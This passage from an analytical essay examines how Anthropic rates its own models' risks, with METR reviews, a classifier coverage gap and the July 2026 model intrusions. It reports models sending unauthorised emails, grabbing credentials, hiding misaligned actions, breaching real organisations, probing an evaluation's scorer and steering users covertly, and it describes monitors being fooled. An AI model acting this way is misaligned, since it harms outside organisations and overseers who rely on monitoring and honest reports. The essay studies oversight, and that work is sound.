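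By then the answers mattered less, because Anthropic had changed the threshold. Under the new policy, a model had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Five people could think that Mythos Preview might replace a junior researcher without thinking it met the new threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model did not meet it, relying mainly on the judgement of one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going.

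Anthropic admitted that the basis for this judgement was hard to convey, and gave examples of the model's failures instead. In one, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. In another, it left errors in a technical tutorial it had written, even after the user had twice asked for a check. Outsiders can dispute these examples, but staff chose them to illustrate the model's limits, and could presumably have found as many to illustrate its strengths.

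### How the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic also publishes ratings of the risk that its models will act on aims of their own, for instance by sabotaging research or weakening safeguards.

| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Its rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed in summer 2025 | Very low, not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
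| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Company-wide risk in high-stakes settings | Low |

Employees wrote the first of these assessments, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and other employees reviewed it. One of the two internal reviewers was Evan Hubinger, who later publicly called the risk from present models low.

Anthropic attached no probabilities to the words "low" and "very low", so nobody can say how far the rating moved between June and August. The company itself mixed up the two in the June card, whose executive summary described the risk as "low" until Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" to match a later section. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the original rating rests on the claim that there is no "significant risk" of the models acting on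 their own in ways that would do much to bring about a later catastrophe. Two people could accept this claim and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

The August report is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure unrelated to a model's aims. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that block help with biological weapons, and they did not run on conversations with its contractors for eleven months. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and that, after disclosing it, the company raised a second rating, for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Neither rating went above "low".

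A gap like this can matter more than an error about the model. Suppose classifiers block 99% of dangerous requests when they are running, but don't run on 5% of the traffic. The share of dangerous requests that get through is then

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%,

about six times what the staff believe it to be. Contractors are less likely than strangers to be planning an attack, so the real increase was probably smaller. But anybody at Anthropic who estimated this risk before April 2026 on the assumption that the classifiers covered everything was working from a false premise, however well they understood the model.

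The misalignment rating also depends on safeguards, mainly other AI systems that monitor the models' work inside the company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that these monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that people read about 50 of them. Anthropic said in its August report that it had not extensively evaluated the steps in which AI summarises the flagged material and people review it. Staff who say they have seen few signs of serious misbehaviour are therefore relying heavily on the monitors to notice it and pass it on.

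OpenAI's figures are equally hard to interpret. Pistillo and colleagues infer from its reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' internal work reaches a human reviewer, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for those reviewers as future work. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". That frank statement covers the whole industry and gives no estimate for any particular OpenAI model. Because each company chooses what to disclose and in what units, readers can't tell whether Anthropic's staff are more or less lenient about their models than staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

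### What outsiders made of the same evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but did not think Anthropic had shown this. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report.

METR relied instead on its own tests of the model, and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use didn't exist when the company decided to release the model in February, so the staff's judgement had less support then than it has in hindsight.

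METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning that if a model can't fully automate research, the danger from automated research is low. AI could take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, and progress might still become dangerously fast. Later developments make this objection look sensible. Pistillo and colleagues cite a November assessment in which METR found that AI systems were probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. In the same month, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration.

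METR judged the misalignment reports less harshly. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear, though some parts could use more analysis.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an outside assessment, examined AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, that the agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", meaning copies of themselves running without the company's permission. This is consistent with a "very low" risk of catastrophe, since a small rogue deployment falls far short of one, but it gives a different picture of the same few months. METR published the report in May, before the summer's intrusions became public.

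### When the companies tested each other

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the findings that August. Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own, but was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, particularly over their willingness to help with misuse. Anthropic therefore did not simply favor Claude, but it could still have rated Claude too generously, since o3 might have deserved a bigger lead.

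A slightly different design would have measured this. Let each company rate both companies' models for danger from 0 to 10, and suppose that company A gives its own model 2 and B's model 5, while company B gives its own model 3 and A's model 4. Each company thinks the other's model is worse, by 3 points and by 1 point. Some of this may reflect a real difference between the models, but a real difference widens one company's gap by exactly as much as it narrows the other's. Adding the two gaps cancels it out:

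(5 − 2) + (4 − 3) = 4.

The two companies are therefore lenient towards their own models by 4 points in total, or 2 each on average.

The sum is meaningful only if both companies use the same tests and the same scale, and in 2025 each used its own. A company has also usually spent months fixing the faults its own tests reveal, so its models have an advantage on those tests even if it judges them without leniency. The exercise helped find faults that one company had missed in its own models, but it couldn't show how generously either company judges itself.

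### The July 2026 intrusions as a check

On 30 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own models. Anadolu Agency reported that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some as early as April. Pistillo and colleagues list later reports of break-ins by Google's and Meta's models.

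Anthropic's staff had reported milder behaviour of this kind. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company's February report on Opus 4.6, which describes the model sending unauthorised emails to complete tasks and aggressively acquiring authentication tokens, the credentials that let a program into other systems. In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic described "a willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks" and, in rare cases with earlier versions, active attempts to hide those actions. The company did not believe this significantly raised the risk of seriously harmful actions.

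The intrusions resemble the behaviour described in April, but on a larger scale. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack in August and concluded that it seemed aimed mainly at working out how the evaluation's scorer worked. That is also a misaligned action taken to complete a difficult task. So the staff had recognised the tendency but underestimated how far it could go.

Anthropic's own incidents are harder to interpret because the evaluations were misconfigured. A model told to attack a practice target may not realise that the target is real. In that case, the staff's mistake was to trust their test environment, much as they had trusted the classifiers. Some of the intrusions also happened before the June card, which gave a rating of "very low". Either staff didn't know about those intrusions when they wrote the card, which would suggest a weakness in monitoring, or they knew and didn't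 think the intrusions changed the rating.

None of this refutes a low estimate of catastrophe. If the danger comes through break-ins of this kind, then

P(catastrophe) = P(intrusion) × P(catastrophe | intrusion).

Suppose one employee put the chance of a serious intrusion this year at 1% and a colleague put it at 50%. Both thought an intrusion would have a 0.1% chance of ending in catastrophe, so their overall estimates of catastrophe were 0.001% and 0.05%. If an intrusion happens, the odds shift by 50 to 1 in the colleague's favour, and the first employee was clearly overconfident. But the colleague's estimate of catastrophe before the intrusion, though fifty times the employee's, was only one in 2,000, which many people would still call very low.

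The intrusions ended without disaster, but this is weak evidence about the second probability. After ten harmless intrusions, the chance that the next one ends in catastrophe could still be as high as 26%, by the same kind of calculation used for the 16 survey answers. Showing that the chance is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless intrusions. An employee who finds the harmless outcomes reassuring and a critic who treats them as near misses are both relying on very little data.

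The intrusions would have been a better test if staff had published a probability for them in advance. Anthropic's ratings cover only the final catastrophe, so the company can be repeatedly surprised by events that could lead to one without any rating turning out to be wrong.

### Why the ratings are low

The simplest explanation for a low rating is that the risk is low. METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 is good evidence for this, because METR's reviewers have no shares in Anthropic and presumably went into the work because they worry about AI. They did find fault, but they still accepted the conclusion.

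Private knowledge accounts for part of the difference between what Anthropic claimed and what it proved. If staff are more confident because they have seen more, outsiders who see the same material should become more confident too. This happened when Anthropic showed METR results from internal monitoring, details of how employees used the model and examples of its mistakes, which METR considered meaningful evidence of lower risk. But METR still needed evidence from outside the company before it would call the risk very low, so what the staff knew doesn't seem to have been enough to justify their confidence.

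The documents contain little evidence about selection, because nobody recorded what the survey respondents believed when they joined. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave the less convenient answer, so staff at least did not all hold the same view.

Motivated belief should affect how people handle evidence, and there are some signs of this. Anthropic queried only the alarming answers, counted a missing answer as a no and worded the survey in a way that encouraged reassuring answers. The risk report also left out the survey's word "modest" when describing improvements to scaffolding, which made the result sound stronger than it was. If each slip were equally likely to favour or hurt the company, all four would favour it one time in 16. But the slips weren't independent, and METR was looking for weaknesses in a reassuring argument, so it would be less likely to notice slips that hurt the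 company.

Other choices by the company went against its interest. It published the original split of 11, three and two, and few outsiders could have questioned the final figure without it. It left the Mythos Preview answers uncorrected, though it expected corrections to help, and it raised two ratings in August, when it was preparing to sell shares.

The low rating for Opus 4.6 on automated research is explained well enough by its accuracy and by what staff knew privately. Motivation more plausibly explains how certain Anthropic was when it first presented the rating. Events have given less support to the misalignment ratings for later models, and the company's change from "very low" to "low" suggests that some of its earlier confidence was misplaced.

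### Remedies

The easiest improvement is to ask for a percentage and publish all the answers. METR recommended either this or an extra option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", along with a larger sample, neutral wording and a description of how much each person had used the model. The spread of answers matters because a single worried employee may have seen something the others haven't. If 15 people say 1% and one says 60%, the median is 1% and the mean is 4.7%, but the reason for the 60% is more useful than either figure. A company that wants to clarify answers should talk to a random selection of respondents, including some who saw no problem.

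Blind rating can also show whether raters can recognise danger at all. Pistillo and colleagues propose deliberately putting flaws in AI agents' work to see whether human reviewers catch them. They describe precedents from other fields. American airport security adds fictitious weapons to the X-ray images that screeners watch, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator already knows.

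An AI company could do the same with its risk ratings. Anthropic's researchers have already trained a deliberately misaligned model, known as Hacker-Opus, and Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations failed to tell it from production models. Staff could rate anonymous files of test results, some from a model about to go on sale and some from a model like Hacker-Opus. The value of a "very low" rating depends on

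P(rated very low | model is safe) / P(rated very low | model is misaligned).

If raters call 95% of safe models and 90% of misaligned ones very low risk, a safe model is only 1.06 times as likely to get that rating as a misaligned one. The rating is then almost no evidence that a model is safe, even if it happens to be right. Raters who know about the test will probably be more careful than usual, so the test would tend to overstate how well they normally tell the two apart.

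A blind test of this kind would also help with a newer problem, which is that staff who rely on a model to summarise the evidence about it may unknowingly pass on the model's own conclusion. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it. The company didn't think this created a significant risk for that model, but acknowledged that the practice could let a misaligned model influence its own assessment. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had covertly been assigned to favour.

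Mixed panels could include former employees and people from METR, a rival company and a university. A rival's staff have an interest in finding danger, but they know how frontier models behave, and their bias would at least be opposite to that of the company's own staff. Everyone should record an estimate before the discussion starts, because an hour of opposing arguments did not remove the debaters' bias in Schwardmann's study, and the panelists who know most about the model will usually be the ones who built it.

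In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too. There is a small precedent, which METR (2026) describes in a progress report. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR concluded, however, that current models would find this very hard, because they have to do much of their planning in writing, and monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. An outsider could hardly have learned either finding from a finished risk report.

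Working inside a company doesn't make an evaluator independent, however. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research* page, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review of the staff survey but didn't use it, and METR wants to limit such rights to the removal of sensitive details. Pistillo and colleagues write that METR's November assessment of Anthropic was the most extensive independent assessment so far, but that redactions covered most of the decisive evidence and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through.

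An embedded evaluator will also socialize with the staff, and may come to see the company as they do. Short postings would limit this, but would replace evaluators just as they begin to understand the systems. It would help more if evaluators wrote down their estimates when they arrived, as Carlsmith did before joining Anthropic, and again when they left. They would also need to finish their work before a model's release and be free to publish their disagreement. METR's criticism of the Opus 4.6 survey, for example, appeared in May, about three months after customers started using the model.
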